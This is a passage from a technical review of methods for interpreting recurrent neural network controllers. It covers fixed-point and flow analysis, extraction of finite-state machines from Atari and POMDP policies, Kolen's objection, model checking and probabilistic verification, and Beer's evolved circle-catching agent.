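These lengths apply only to small displacements around one point. If a program simulates the one-unit memory from the first section in steps of a tenth of its time constant, λ is 1.10 at the middle fixed point (at 4) and about 0.92 at the outer two. A small disturbance at an outer point shrinks by about two-thirds in 12 steps. The unit still stores its bit indefinitely, because the bit depends on which outer point the state is near, and this kind of memory is more secure when disturbances decay quickly.

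Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which make the displacement rotate as it shrinks or grows. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, specified by a constant input. For each input, they found a fixed point in the middle of the network's loop, with one pair of eigenvalues that made the state spiral outwards. The speed of rotation there closely matched the required frequency. The loops ran far from these fixed points, so they checked the approximation along the loops and found that its linear part was always at least twice as large as the next term.

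### Holding, choosing, accumulating and switching

A stable fixed point can explain how an agent holds a choice, because the network's state returns to that point after small disturbances. The states that flow to the point form its basin of attraction. In a one-unit network, an unstable fixed point separates two choices, as the value 4 does above. In larger networks, saddles usually do this.

Sussillo and Barak analysed a network of 1,000 units that remembered three independent bits, each set by brief pulses of +1 or −1. They found 26 fixed points, of which eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, so a state could approach along 999 directions and leave either way along the remaining one. The other two points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. As the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse that should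 flip one bit, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle, then crossed into the basin of another stable point. The saddle explains why a weak pulse leaves the memory unchanged and a slightly stronger one flips the bit.

A line of fixed points can explain how an agent accumulates evidence. The simplest example is h(t+1) = h(t) + o(t), where o is +1 for evidence that favours left, −1 for evidence that favours right, and 0 otherwise. When o is 0, every value of h is a fixed point and the eigenvalue λ is exactly 1, so h keeps a running total. A large network can do the same if it has an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and eigenvalues smaller in magnitude in all other directions.

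Training rarely produces a perfect line of fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires it to store two numbers. It developed a nearly flat sheet of slow points that contained only two true fixed points. The state drifted across the sheet so slowly that they had to run the network for 1,000 seconds to map the drift, whereas a typical trial lasted about 30 seconds. They then replaced the network with a series of linear systems, always using the one for the nearest slow point. After each pulse, the replacement stored the new value with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and shifted the older value into its new place with an error of 0.074. The linear systems therefore reproduce most of what the network does with a pulse, though less accurately for the older value.

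A bifurcation is a qualitative change in the flow as a parameter, such as an input, changes. For example, a fixed point may appear or disappear. The one-unit memory switches on this way when its input rises above about 1.07. Just above that limit, the flow is still slow where the fixed point was. At an input of 1.2, the unit takes about 12 time constants to pass 4, compared with about three at an input of 2. Sussillo and Barak call such a slow place a ghost, and minimising q finds it too. In *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours*, Dack, Plesa and Ouldridge (2026) trained model chemical networks to switch behaviour through bifurcations. Training could succeed even when they specified only the desired behaviour for each parameter range.

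### Learning without changing the weights

Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, used flow to explain how a network of three CTRNN units learns which food is edible. There are two smells and two environments. In environment A, the food with the first smell is edible and the other is not, and in environment B it is the other way round. On each trial, the circuit receives a smell, opens or closes a simulated mouth, and later receives positive or negative reinforcement. The environment can change without warning. The best circuit scored 99.97 per cent on ten-trial sequences with one such change, although its weights never changed. (The scoring did not count the unavoidable mistake just after a change.)

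Phattanasri and colleagues mapped the circuit's flow separately for each of five constant inputs: no input, each smell, and each kind of reinforcement. With no input, the circuit has two stable fixed points, and it stores which environment it is in by which basin its state occupies between trials. A recording of the units would wrongly suggest that a connection changes, because the third unit's output is almost identical to the mouth unit's in environment B and almost a mirror image of it in environment A.

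Suppose the circuit is in the basin for environment A and receives the first smell. The state moves towards a point where the mouth is open, which is correct in A. If the environment has changed to B, opening the mouth brings negative reinforcement. The flow under that input moves the state far enough that it is in the basin for B when the reinforcement ends. The next time the first smell arrives, the state starts from a different place and follows a different path, so the mouth stays closed.

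The inputs often change before the state reaches a fixed point, so the explanation needs both the fixed points and the transients, which are the paths between them. Because the inputs are nearly constant between switches, Phattanasri and colleagues could build each path from the five maps.

When the weights could also change during a circuit's lifetime, learning became harder to evolve. Only 2 of 15 searches for six-unit circuits succeeded. In the best of these circuits, the weights changed about as quickly as the units' activity, so the weights behaved more like extra hidden values than like a slow record of experience.

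### Standing and stepping

In the 2023 study of four-legged robots described earlier, Rush and colleagues also compared the fixed points of a robust controller and a fragile one, with sensory input set to zero. The robust controller had two stable points with a saddle between them. The fragile one had seven fixed points, of which two were stable, one was on the border of stability, and four were saddles. When commanded to stand still with all sensor readings at zero, the robust robot balanced without moving its feet, while the fragile one stepped in place. Rush and colleagues attribute the stepping to the more complicated flow.

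Their explanation of the test weakens this conclusion. The layers before the LSTM contain constant bias terms, so the LSTM still receives some input when every sensor reads zero. Without those terms, they would expect both controllers to settle at a stable point and both robots to stand still. If so, the extra saddles are not enough to produce stepping, and the explanation has to include this constant input. Repeating the fixed-point search with that input would be a better test. The comparison also covers only one controller of each kind, so it cannot show that fragile controllers generally have more saddles.

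### Walking and tangling

A walking controller does not rest at a fixed point. Its hidden state goes round a loop once per stride, and most of this movement shows up in a few principal components. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, measured how tangled such loops are, using a formula from research on monkeys:

Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)‖² / (‖x(t) − x(t′)‖² + ε)

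Here x is the state, ẋ is its velocity, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Tangling is high when the state passes through nearly the same place at two times but moves in different directions. A circle traversed once every 2π units of time has a Q of about 1 everywhere. A figure of eight, with x = (sin t, sin 2t), reaches a Q of 40 at its crossing if ε is set to a tenth of the variance, as in the robot study.

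With a constant input, each state has only one successor, so a path that returns to an earlier state must follow the same course again. It can leave in a different direction only if something outside the state, such as a sensor reading, has changed. A system that produces its own rhythm should therefore have low tangling.

In the robot, the LSTM's state traced a smooth, nearly circular loop, while the twelve motor commands traced a more tangled path, something like a figure of eight. The state's loops for seven walking speeds, from 0.8 to 2 metres per second, lay side by side without visible overlap, which lets the state move faster in one loop than in another. In a 2024 study, Rush and colleagues found that forward and backward walking used largely different directions in the hidden state, with an overlap of 0.24 on a scale where identical activity scores 1. Left and right turns overlapped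 more, at 0.40.

Low tangling is weak evidence that the LSTM generates the rhythm, because the measurements used its cell state, which tends to change smoothly even when sensors drive it. The clamping experiment from 2024 also showed that such a robot can walk even when its recurrent state does not change.

After a push, the hidden state returned to its loop within one or two strides. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert take this as proof of a stable limit cycle. But the robot's body and sensor readings were also returning to normal, so the experiment shows only that the controller and body together have a stable cycle. A later section treats the two as one system. Such a cycle would also explain why some artificial pushes to the hidden state permanently shifted the timing of the robot's steps while others faded. A push along the loop moves the state to a different stage of the cycle, and nothing corrects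 the shift, whereas the effect of a push off the loop dies away.

More recently, Carina Curto and colleagues used the rules of attractor networks to design a network with attractors for gaits, as described in Brown University's *Artificial neural network reproduces gait patterns of four-legged animals* (2026). Their network shows that attractors can maintain gait patterns, but not that a controller trained by reinforcement learning uses them.

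### Following a smell

In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) looked for fixed points in the controllers of agents that fly to the source of an odour, and found none. Each controller is a vanilla RNN with 64 units that makes 25 decisions per second. It receives the wind relative to the agent's heading and the odour concentration at the agent's location. The odour arrives in separate puffs, so an agent inside the plume often smells nothing.

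The agents behaved in three ways, depending mainly on how long ago they had last detected the odour. They flew towards the source while puffs arrived less than half a second apart, made large sideways movements after a slightly longer gap, and spiralled or swung from side to side after a second or more. In four of the five agents examined, the hidden state moved through a funnel-shaped region during tracking and round a loop when the agent was lost. Singh and colleagues concluded that existing fixed-point methods did not apply to such structures.

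However, the networks must have fixed points. Every tanh unit stays between −1 and 1, so for a constant observation, the update rule continuously maps a 64-dimensional cube into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any such map has at least one fixed point. The search must have missed these points, perhaps because they lie far from the states that the agents visit. If so, they may explain little of the agents' behaviour.

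The loop in the hidden state could also have more than one cause. A lost agent turns repeatedly, and because it senses the wind relative to its heading, each turn changes the wind reading. The hidden state might cycle because the network oscillates on its own, because the wind reading cycles, or because each sustains the other. Running the network with a constant wind reading would show whether it can sustain the loop alone.

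Singh and colleagues calculated memory lengths from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at every step of six flights. Most were under 12 steps, or half a second, but the longest in each agent ranged from 56.5 to 116.5 steps, or about 2.3 to 4.7 seconds. They concluded that the task mostly requires short memories, with longer ones for plumes that change direction. The calculation used the hidden states from the flights but set the observation to zero, so the memory lengths during odour contact could be quite different. In a tanh network, a unit whose total input is 0 passes on small changes at full strength, but if an odour raises that total to 2, it passes them on at only 7 per cent of their size.

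The preprint *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021) also reports that, in four of the five agents, the hidden state took longer to reach its "lost" region after the agent left the plume than to reach its tracking region after the agent re-entered. Real flies similarly take about twice as long to start searching sideways after losing an odour as to surge upwind after finding one. A slow transition to the lost region would keep an agent from giving up during a short gap between puffs.

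Later studies have varied the agent's memory and body. *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind* (2026) gives its agent a single internal variable, the time since it last detected the odour. The flow is trivial because this variable rises steadily and returns to zero at each detection. A similar variable best separates the three behaviours of Singh's agents, but their hidden states also contain other information, such as average odour concentration. *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation* (2026) uses a recurrent controller in an unsteady fluid flow, and cites earlier findings that a finite memory is enough for odour search and that this memory has an optimal length. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to understand Odor Plume Tracking*, a preliminary comparison, found compact, lower-dimensional activity in walking agents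 and higher-dimensional activity in flying ones. Whether plume tracking has a simple flow may therefore depend on how the agent moves.

### When the input keeps changing

Almost all of these analyses freeze the input, but an acting agent's observations keep changing, partly because of its own actions. Frozen-input results are nearly exact only if the controller settles much faster than its input changes. Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network met this condition because its input was constant. For their other two networks, they studied the periods between brief input pulses and left continuously varying inputs to future research.

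A simple unit with the update h(t+1) = λh(t) + (1 − λ)o(t) shows the size of the error. When the observation o is constant, the fixed point is o itself. If o rises steadily, h never reaches the moving fixed point. It stays behind by nine steps' worth of change with λ = 0.9, and by 99 steps' worth with λ = 0.99. The condition is therefore hardest to meet along the directions that store the most history, which are often the ones researchers most want to explain.

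A network that is stable under each constant input can become unstable when the inputs change. Suppose a network has two hidden values, and observation A turns a disturbance (a, b) into (0.5a + 2b, 0.5b), while observation B turns it into (0.5a, 2a + 0.5b). Under either observation alone, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and every disturbance eventually dies out. But if the observations alternate, starting with B, a disturbance of (1, 0) grows to (4.25, 1) after two steps and about (19, 4.5) after four.

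Feedback through the environment causes a further error. For the rule h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) + 0.1o(t), an analysis that holds the observation o fixed gives a memory of 9.5 steps. If the agent's actions make o(t) equal to 2h(t), the true multiplier on h is 1.1, and any disturbance to h grows. If they make o(t) equal to −4h(t), the multiplier is 0.5 and the memory lasts about 1.4 steps.

The state of the body can matter just as much. The most robust controller in the 2024 robot study recovered from 98 per cent of hard sideways pushes at the start of a stride, but from only 5 per cent of those 200 milliseconds later. A list of fixed points for one frozen observation cannot predict that difference because it does not include where the legs are.

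When the input switches between a few steady levels, a researcher can map the flow for each level and follow the state from one map to the next, as Phattanasri and colleagues did. Beer extended this approach to an agent that catches circles, whose sensor readings vary continuously, as a later section explains. For an arbitrary sequence of observations, a researcher can calculate the Jacobian at each step using the real observation, then multiply them together. In the example with A and B, this gives a growth factor of about 4.5 every two steps. The product correctly describes small disturbances when the observations are replayed, but it still leaves out how the agent's actions affect what it observes next.

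Other methods improve the search for fixed points or the description of the flow, but still need a constant input. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) presents an algorithm that locates fixed points and cycles exactly in piecewise-linear networks. Each on/off pattern of units in such a network has its own linear update rule, so the algorithm can solve for that rule's fixed point and check that the point produces the same pattern. With 64 units there are about 18 billion billion patterns, so the algorithm uses a heuristic to choose which to try. This would help find fixed points that an ordinary search misses.

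*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) fits polynomial equations to the slow movement of a trained network's state on low-dimensional surfaces that attract nearby states. These equations can describe curved paths far from a fixed point, where a linear approximation may fail. But the surfaces begin at steady states, so the method is easiest to apply when the input stays constant. If the agent's actions affect its observations, the equations also have to include the body and the environment.

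## Summarising the hidden state as a finite-state machine

If a controller's hidden state stays near a few attractors most of the time, a researcher can replace the vector with the name of the nearest attractor. A table can then describe the agent's behaviour by giving the action and the next state for each named state and observation, so that a person can work out by hand what the agent will do. Such a table is a finite-state machine, or a finite-state controller when it runs an agent.

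A grouping of hidden states works as a finite-state machine if all the states in a group lead to the same action and, for each observation, to the same next group. The groups don't have to be attractors.

### The one-unit memory as a table

Without input, the single-unit memory from the first section has stable resting values near 0.17 and 7.83. Call its state "low" below 4 and "high" above 4, and suppose that a motor runs whenever the state is high. If the input is always +2, 0 or −2, and each value lasts at least five time constants, this table describes the unit:

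| State | Motor | Next state after +2 | After 0 | After −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | off | High | Low | Low |
| High | on | High | High | Low |

The table is correct because a held input beyond about 1.07 in size leaves the unit only one resting value.

The table is wrong for short pulses. If an input of +2 lasts only half a time constant, the unit rises from 0.17 to about 1.0 and then falls back, although the table gives "high" as the next state. Six such pulses in a row bring it only to about 3.8, and the seventh takes it past 4. A correct table for short pulses would have to split "low" into several states that count recent pulses, and add more states for pauses, when the unit falls part of the way back. The number of states therefore depends on the inputs the agent will receive.

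The observer's choice of boundary also matters. With a boundary at 3, values of 3.5 and 5 would both count as high. But without input, a unit at 3.5 falls to 0.17 and a unit at 5 rises to 7.83, so the table would need conflicting entries for the same state and input. Such conflicts are a sign that a grouping is too coarse.

### From clusters to a machine that plays Atari

In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues clustered the hidden states of networks trained on simple formal languages and treated each cluster as one state of a finite-state machine. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) describes these attempts as highly successful on synthetic data. Controllers are harder to summarise this way because their observations may be images, which almost never repeat exactly.

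Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, made both the hidden state and the observation discrete. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the hidden states of a GRU controller. Each unit in the autoencoder's narrowest layer could take only the values −1, 0 or 1. A second autoencoder did the same for the features that the controller extracted from the screen.

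They inserted both autoencoders into the controller, so it ran on the reconstructed values. If its score fell, they trained it further to match the original network's action probabilities. Then they ran it, recorded every transition between codes, and merged redundant states. Two states are redundant if they have the same action and each observation takes them to the same state or to two states that are themselves redundant.

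On three small tasks with known solutions, this method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 settings. The table shows one of the best-scoring machines for each of six Atari games.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
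| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Bowling machine has only one observation, so it plays a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what is on the screen. In the Pong machine, the next state depends only on the observation, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the controller needed no memory.

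The machine scored lower on Breakout because it never pressed the fire button after clearing the first board, which the player must do to continue. The autoencoders had reconstructed this rare situation poorly. A machine can thus match a network in almost every situation and still miss an action on which half the score depends.

### What merging hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the smallest machines hard to interpret. Each state in the merged Pong machine covered screens that had nothing obvious in common. They went back to the unmerged machines and looked for decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation.

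One Pong machine with hundreds of states had a single decision point, which came up once per point played and led into one of three loops. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position, which alternated between even and odd rounds. Danesh and colleagues removed the branches one at a time and measured the score each time. With only one branch left, the machine still played perfectly. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point, including 102 in one Space Invaders machine, without lowering the score.

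One analysis concluded that a Pong controller needs no memory, and the other that it needs no observations. Both can be right because the games were deterministic. If every game unfolds in the same way, each screen corresponds to a particular time step, so the controller can choose its actions from either. Neither conclusion necessarily holds in games with random variation. In preliminary tests on such games, Danesh and colleagues got machines with many states that hardly overlapped between episodes.

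Determinism probably also explains why so many states merged. Pong's 373 states and 372 observations give a table of about 139,000 cells, and a game that always runs the same way fills very few of them. The merging algorithm can combine states if their recorded entries don't conflict, so many states may have merged only because their cells were empty. Results from Lunar Lander, a landing task that varies between runs, fit this explanation. Merging reduced one machine from 1,389 states to 19, but its score fell from 205 to 147, which suggests that merging changed its behaviour.

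The method of Danesh and colleagues worked best on simple control tasks. Their pruned machine for balancing a pole on a cart had four states and two decision points and earned the maximum score. It mostly alternated between pushing left and right, and switched to pushing right when the pole's velocity passed a threshold. But the Lunar Lander machine still had 184 of its 195 decision points after pruning, and the researchers could not describe it concisely.

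### Two ways to extract a controller without opening it

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extracted finite-state machines from a controller's behaviour, without looking at its hidden state. They trained LSTM controllers on simulated tasks and recorded the observations and actions.

One of their methods, automata learning, arranges the recordings as a tree in which each node is a different history. If the network's choices after two histories do not differ statistically, an algorithm called Alergia merges their nodes. The number of states left depends on the data.

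The other method trains a new network to copy the controller's actions, using a memory that can take only N values. Training needs small, smooth changes, but switching between values is a jump, so the network starts with a random blend of the values that gradually narrows to a single one. After training, the researchers feed in every combination of memory value and observation and record the probabilities of each action and each next memory value. The resulting table has no empty cells, unlike those of Koul and colleagues.

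The table shows average results on tasks with 4,800 to 520,000 environment states. Higher values are better, and each network copy has three memory states.

| Task | Possible observations | Original network | Automata learning (states) | Network copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 2,700 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| Network, smaller | 2,200 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
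| Network, larger | 3,700 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| Evade | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| Drone | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

A machine with only three memory states can still need a large table, because it chooses each action from both the memory state and the current observation. The maze needs 66 entries, but the evasion task needs about 474,000. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents an extraction method for very large or infinite sets of inputs, which could help in such cases.

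Similar scores are also weaker evidence than similar actions, because two controllers can reach a goal equally often through different actions. Since neither method uses the hidden state, a match shows that three memory states are enough to perform the task about as well as the network, but not that the network's own memory has three parts.

The finite-state machines performed worse when a single controller had to handle thousands of variants of an environment. In one obstacle-avoidance task, the performance gap between the original network and the machine widened as the network improved. The copying network matched the original when Hudák and colleagues let it use continuous memory values, so the limit on memory states had caused the gap.

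### Kolen's objection

The one-unit memory has a right place for the boundary, but Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that some networks have none. By the standard definition, two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for all future inputs. Kolen built a three-unit network that outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise, and started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, some points gave A and others gave B. After 50 steps, the points had spread over the whole attractor.

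This network is chaotic. However finely a researcher divides its state space, the states in each region eventually separate, so the extracted machine seems to move at random even though the network is deterministic.

Kolen also argued that the observer's labels affect how complex a system appears. Suppose someone watches a dot on a spinning wheel and, at regular intervals, writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's of nearly the same length. To describe wheels of every speed, a grammar has to match the lengths of the two runs, which no finite-state machine can do for runs of unlimited length. If the observer adds a third region in the middle, the grammar has to match three runs, which requires an even more powerful grammar. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, got the same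 effect from a single system whose speed drifts.

The wheel example is a weaker objection to machines extracted from controllers. The wheel's observer can choose any labels, but a controller's motors or game buttons fix its possible actions, and the extracted machine has to predict those actions. The observer still chooses how finely to divide time and observations, and in the one-unit example that choice determined whether the table was right.

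### When the states are really there

Every controller that runs on a digital computer is a finite-state machine. According to *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026), a recurrent model with B bits of internal state has at most 2^B states. For 32 hidden values of 32 bits each, the limit exceeds 10^308 states, so the useful question is whether a small machine can describe the controller's behaviour well enough.

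*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* cites a 1996 proof by Casey that if a finite-state machine can recognise a language, a recurrent network that robustly learns that language must organise its state space to match the machine. "Robustly" excludes networks in which small errors grow, as they do in Kolen's example.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched this organisation appear. They trained a 100-unit network to report whether it had received an odd or even number of ones, which takes a machine of two states. The training set contained every sequence of up to ten symbols. At first, the network gave each sequence its own hidden state, so the extracted machine was a large tree. Then hidden states began to merge, until the machine became finite and the network also worked on much longer sequences. They tested lengths of up to 10,000.

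All 103,460 pairs of merged states matched on every possible future output in the data, so the merging was consistent with Kolen's definition of a state as far as the data could test it. Training caused the merging, and the researchers only observed it. However, the states for some short sequences stayed separate even though they were redundant, so the network's finite-state machine can be larger than the task requires.

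Other networks solve tasks that no finite-state machine can. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes networks that learn to use their transient dynamics to predict languages requiring unlimited counting. A finite-state machine could match such a network only on inputs up to some length.

### Proving that the machine is right

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) replace fidelity tests with proofs. Their controllers move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. They learned by imitating the actions of an expert program, without access to its internal states. After training on 25 binary additions of numbers with at most three digits, some controllers could add numbers of 5,000 digits. The longest of these additions took 50,070,010 correct actions in a row.

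Even so, testing cannot settle whether a controller has learned addition. Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state machine that matches the 11-state expert on every addition of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such controllers, how long the test inputs must be for agreement on them to guarantee agreement on all inputs. This is because the grid can store unlimited information.

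To extract a machine, they grouped hidden states that lay within a distance ε of each other. If this produced conflicting transitions, such as those caused by the misplaced boundary at 3, they halved ε and started again. In one example, the machine stopped changing after 23 runs. For some controllers, they used a design whose weights are transition probabilities and kept only the most likely transition.

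They then proved that eight extracted machines are equivalent to their experts on valid inputs of every length. Some of the machines add or multiply, and others can simulate any binary Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. The proofs hold regardless of how the researchers chose ε, which addresses part of Kolen's objection.

Extending a proof to the original network requires the further assumption that no future run will leave the extracted set of states and transitions. Papazov and colleagues support this assumption with tests but do not prove it. They also note that machines with different numbers of states can carry out the same algorithm, so equivalence does not identify a unique internal organisation.

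### Checking whether an agent is safe

A finite-state machine lets a program called a model checker cover every possible run, whereas a plot of the hidden state shows only recorded runs. The model checker also needs a finite model of the environment. It pairs each environment state with each memory state and follows all the transitions between pairs. In the drone task, three memory states and 520,000 environment states give at most 1.56 million pairs. The model checker can then calculate the exact probability that the agent reaches its goal, or determine whether the agent can ever crash.

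Hudák and colleagues calculated their machines' values this way, but had to estimate the networks' values from 512 simulated runs. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) used Koul and colleagues' autoencoders to extract machines for checking against rules about the order of events, such as a robot always recharging before its battery runs out. These rules are written in a notation called temporal logic.

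For the one-unit memory, a researcher can check a rule against the finite-state machine by eye. Suppose the rule is that the motor must stay off after an input of −2 until the next input of +2. The rule holds in the machine because −2 always leads to the low state and only +2 leads from low to high. The rule "an input of +2 always starts the motor" also holds in the machine, but it fails in the real unit whenever the pulse is too short.

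The guarantee therefore covers the machine and the modelled environment. Kolen made an exception for engineers who extract a machine and then discard the network, because the network's real dynamics no longer matter. If the network stays in control, the guarantee also requires evidence that the network and the machine always act the same way.

### Networks too large to divide up

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) object that this kind of discretisation scales exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state, which restricts it to small networks. With three values per unit, eight units have 6,561 possible codes and 32 units have about 1.9 quadrillion.

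A controller can visit far fewer codes than the number possible. Koul and colleagues' Pong controller visited 373 out of about 3 × 10^30. Hudák and colleagues avoid state explosion by fixing the number of memory states in advance, but this lowered the machine's performance in the obstacle-avoidance task. The criticism therefore applies most directly to methods that discretise each unit separately, though other methods may lose accuracy instead.

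Marzari and Marchesini keep the hidden state continuous and estimate what share of the hidden states possible in a given situation would lead to a bad action, such as moving into an obstacle when the agent is next to it. They prove that calculating this share exactly is #P-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist for the general case.

Their method, RNN-ProVe, collects pairs of situations and hidden states during the agent's training. A classifier learns from these to recognise which hidden states are feasible in a given situation. The method then draws random hidden states, discards those that the classifier rejects, and counts how many of the rest produce the bad action. To estimate a share to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

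N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

accepted samples. For a margin of 2 percentage points and a δ of 0.0005, that is about 10,400, whatever the size of the network. The classifier's errors add to the margin.

On a four-by-four navigation grid, RNN-ProVe estimated a violation rate of 1.42 per cent in 0.03 seconds, while an exact calculation took 223 seconds and gave 1.44 per cent. On a 16-by-16 grid, the exact calculation timed out after 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe estimated 0.79 per cent. Without the classifier, the estimate for the smallest grid rose to 23.87 per cent, because most random hidden states could never occur there.

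These rates are a weaker result than a model checker can provide. The margin on the 16-by-16 grid was 2.61 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero or more than 3 per cent. The method also weights all accepted hidden states equally, although the agent may reach some far more often than others. The margin is valid only if the classifier is as accurate on random hidden states as on the examples used to test it. The method has not yet been shown to work on large networks, since the largest in the study had 32 recurrent units, the same number as Hudák and colleagues' LSTM. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still lists recurrent policies and long horizons among the field's open challenges.

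## An evolved agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

The network in Beer's 2003 study is hard to describe as a finite-state machine because it rarely settles into a steady state while an object is falling. Beer therefore mapped what the network would do for each position of the object, then used the map to trace how the network's state and the object's position changed together.

He offered the agent as a case simple enough to work through in detail, not as a model of any animal. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that models like his can be explanatory.

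### The task and the network

The agent is a disc 30 units across that slides left and right along the bottom of a two-dimensional world. One object at a time falls towards it, starting up to 50 units to either side. The agent should be underneath a circle when it lands, and well away from a diamond. The circles are 30 units in diameter, and the diamonds have sides of 30 units, which makes them 42.4 units wide from corner to corner.

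Seven rays fan out upwards from the agent over an angle of 30 degrees. When a ray meets the object, its sensory neuron receives an input that is stronger when the object is closer. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons (neurons between the sensors and the motors), which connect to one another and to themselves. The interneurons drive two motor neurons, so the controller is a CTRNN with 14 neurons. The left half of the network is a mirror image of the right half.

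Two more equations describe the body and the world:

dx/dt = 5(o₁₃ − o₁₄),  dy/dt = −3

Here x is the object's horizontal position relative to the agent, y is the object's height, and o₁₃ and o₁₄ are the motor neurons' outputs, which lie between 0 and 1. The agent can therefore move sideways at up to 5 units per unit of time while the object falls at 3. Even in the last 30 units of the fall, the agent can travel up to 50 units.

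The score for each trial depended on the final horizontal distance between agent and object, with smaller distances scoring higher for circles and larger distances scoring higher for diamonds. Seven of 14 evolutionary searches produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. Beer analysed the best one, which scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials used in evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

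The agent's errors cluster at particular starting positions of the objects. It misses some circles that start in two bands between the positions used in evolution, and it makes mistakes with objects that start very close to its midline. It cannot avoid a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because a symmetrical network with a symmetrical input sends the same signal to both motors, so the agent never moves.

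### Scanning, and the feature that matters

The agent first centers any object in its view, then scans back and forth beneath it. Under a circle, these scans get smaller until the agent stops. Under a diamond, the first half of the movement looks much the same, but at the second reversal the agent pauses and then moves further away.

Scanning probably helps because seven rays give a very coarse picture. Early in a trial, circles and diamonds produce almost the same sensor readings at any single moment.

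Beer changed the objects to find out which difference the agent responds to. A circle of diameter 30 fits exactly inside the diamond, so the shapes differ only at the diamond's four corners, and the agent can sense three of them. Adding a left or right corner to a circle made the agent avoid it. Adding only the bottom corner made very little difference, which suggests that the agent responds to width.

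Beer then varied the width of lines, wedges, ellipses, diamonds and shapes intermediate between circle and diamond. With all of them, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33.1. This width varied slightly with the type of shape, so the agent is also somewhat sensitive to how far an object sticks out towards it. Oddly, the agent also caught many objects about 40 units wide, although it avoided full-sized diamonds and objects between these two widths. No objects about 40 units wide had appeared during evolution.

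The agent's response also depends on the object's height. When Beer held an object still 75 units above the agent, the agent centred a circle and avoided a diamond. At 50 units it did the reverse. This reversal does not happen in a normal trial, because by the time the object is that close, the agent has already centred the circle or moved away from the diamond. But it means that any labelling of the network's responses as "circle" and "diamond" must also specify how far away the object is.

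### A decision that comes undone

Beer swapped circles for diamonds, and diamonds for circles, at different times during the fall. If the agent chose between catching and avoiding at a single moment, only swaps before that moment would change the outcome. Instead, as Beer made the swap later, the outcome switched between catching and avoiding several times.

With a circle, the agent was not committed to either catching or avoiding while it first centred the object. It was mostly committed to catching during the first scan, but lost this commitment during later scans and regained it at each reversal. It stayed largely committed only from the last reversal, at about time 38. With a diamond, it was fairly committed to avoiding by the pause at about time 27, though a swap during the final scan could still sometimes change the result.

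Beer concluded that it makes little sense to say that the agent decides before it acts. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark objects that Beer's test counts only an irreversible commitment as a decision, whereas people often decide firmly and then change their minds. Under either definition, searching the network for the moment when it settles on "circle" would fail.

### Two bundles that wind around each other

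The states of the 14 neurons, together with x and y, make up the 16-dimensional joint state. Because y always decreases, the joint system has no fixed points or cycles, so everything the agent does in a trial is a transient.

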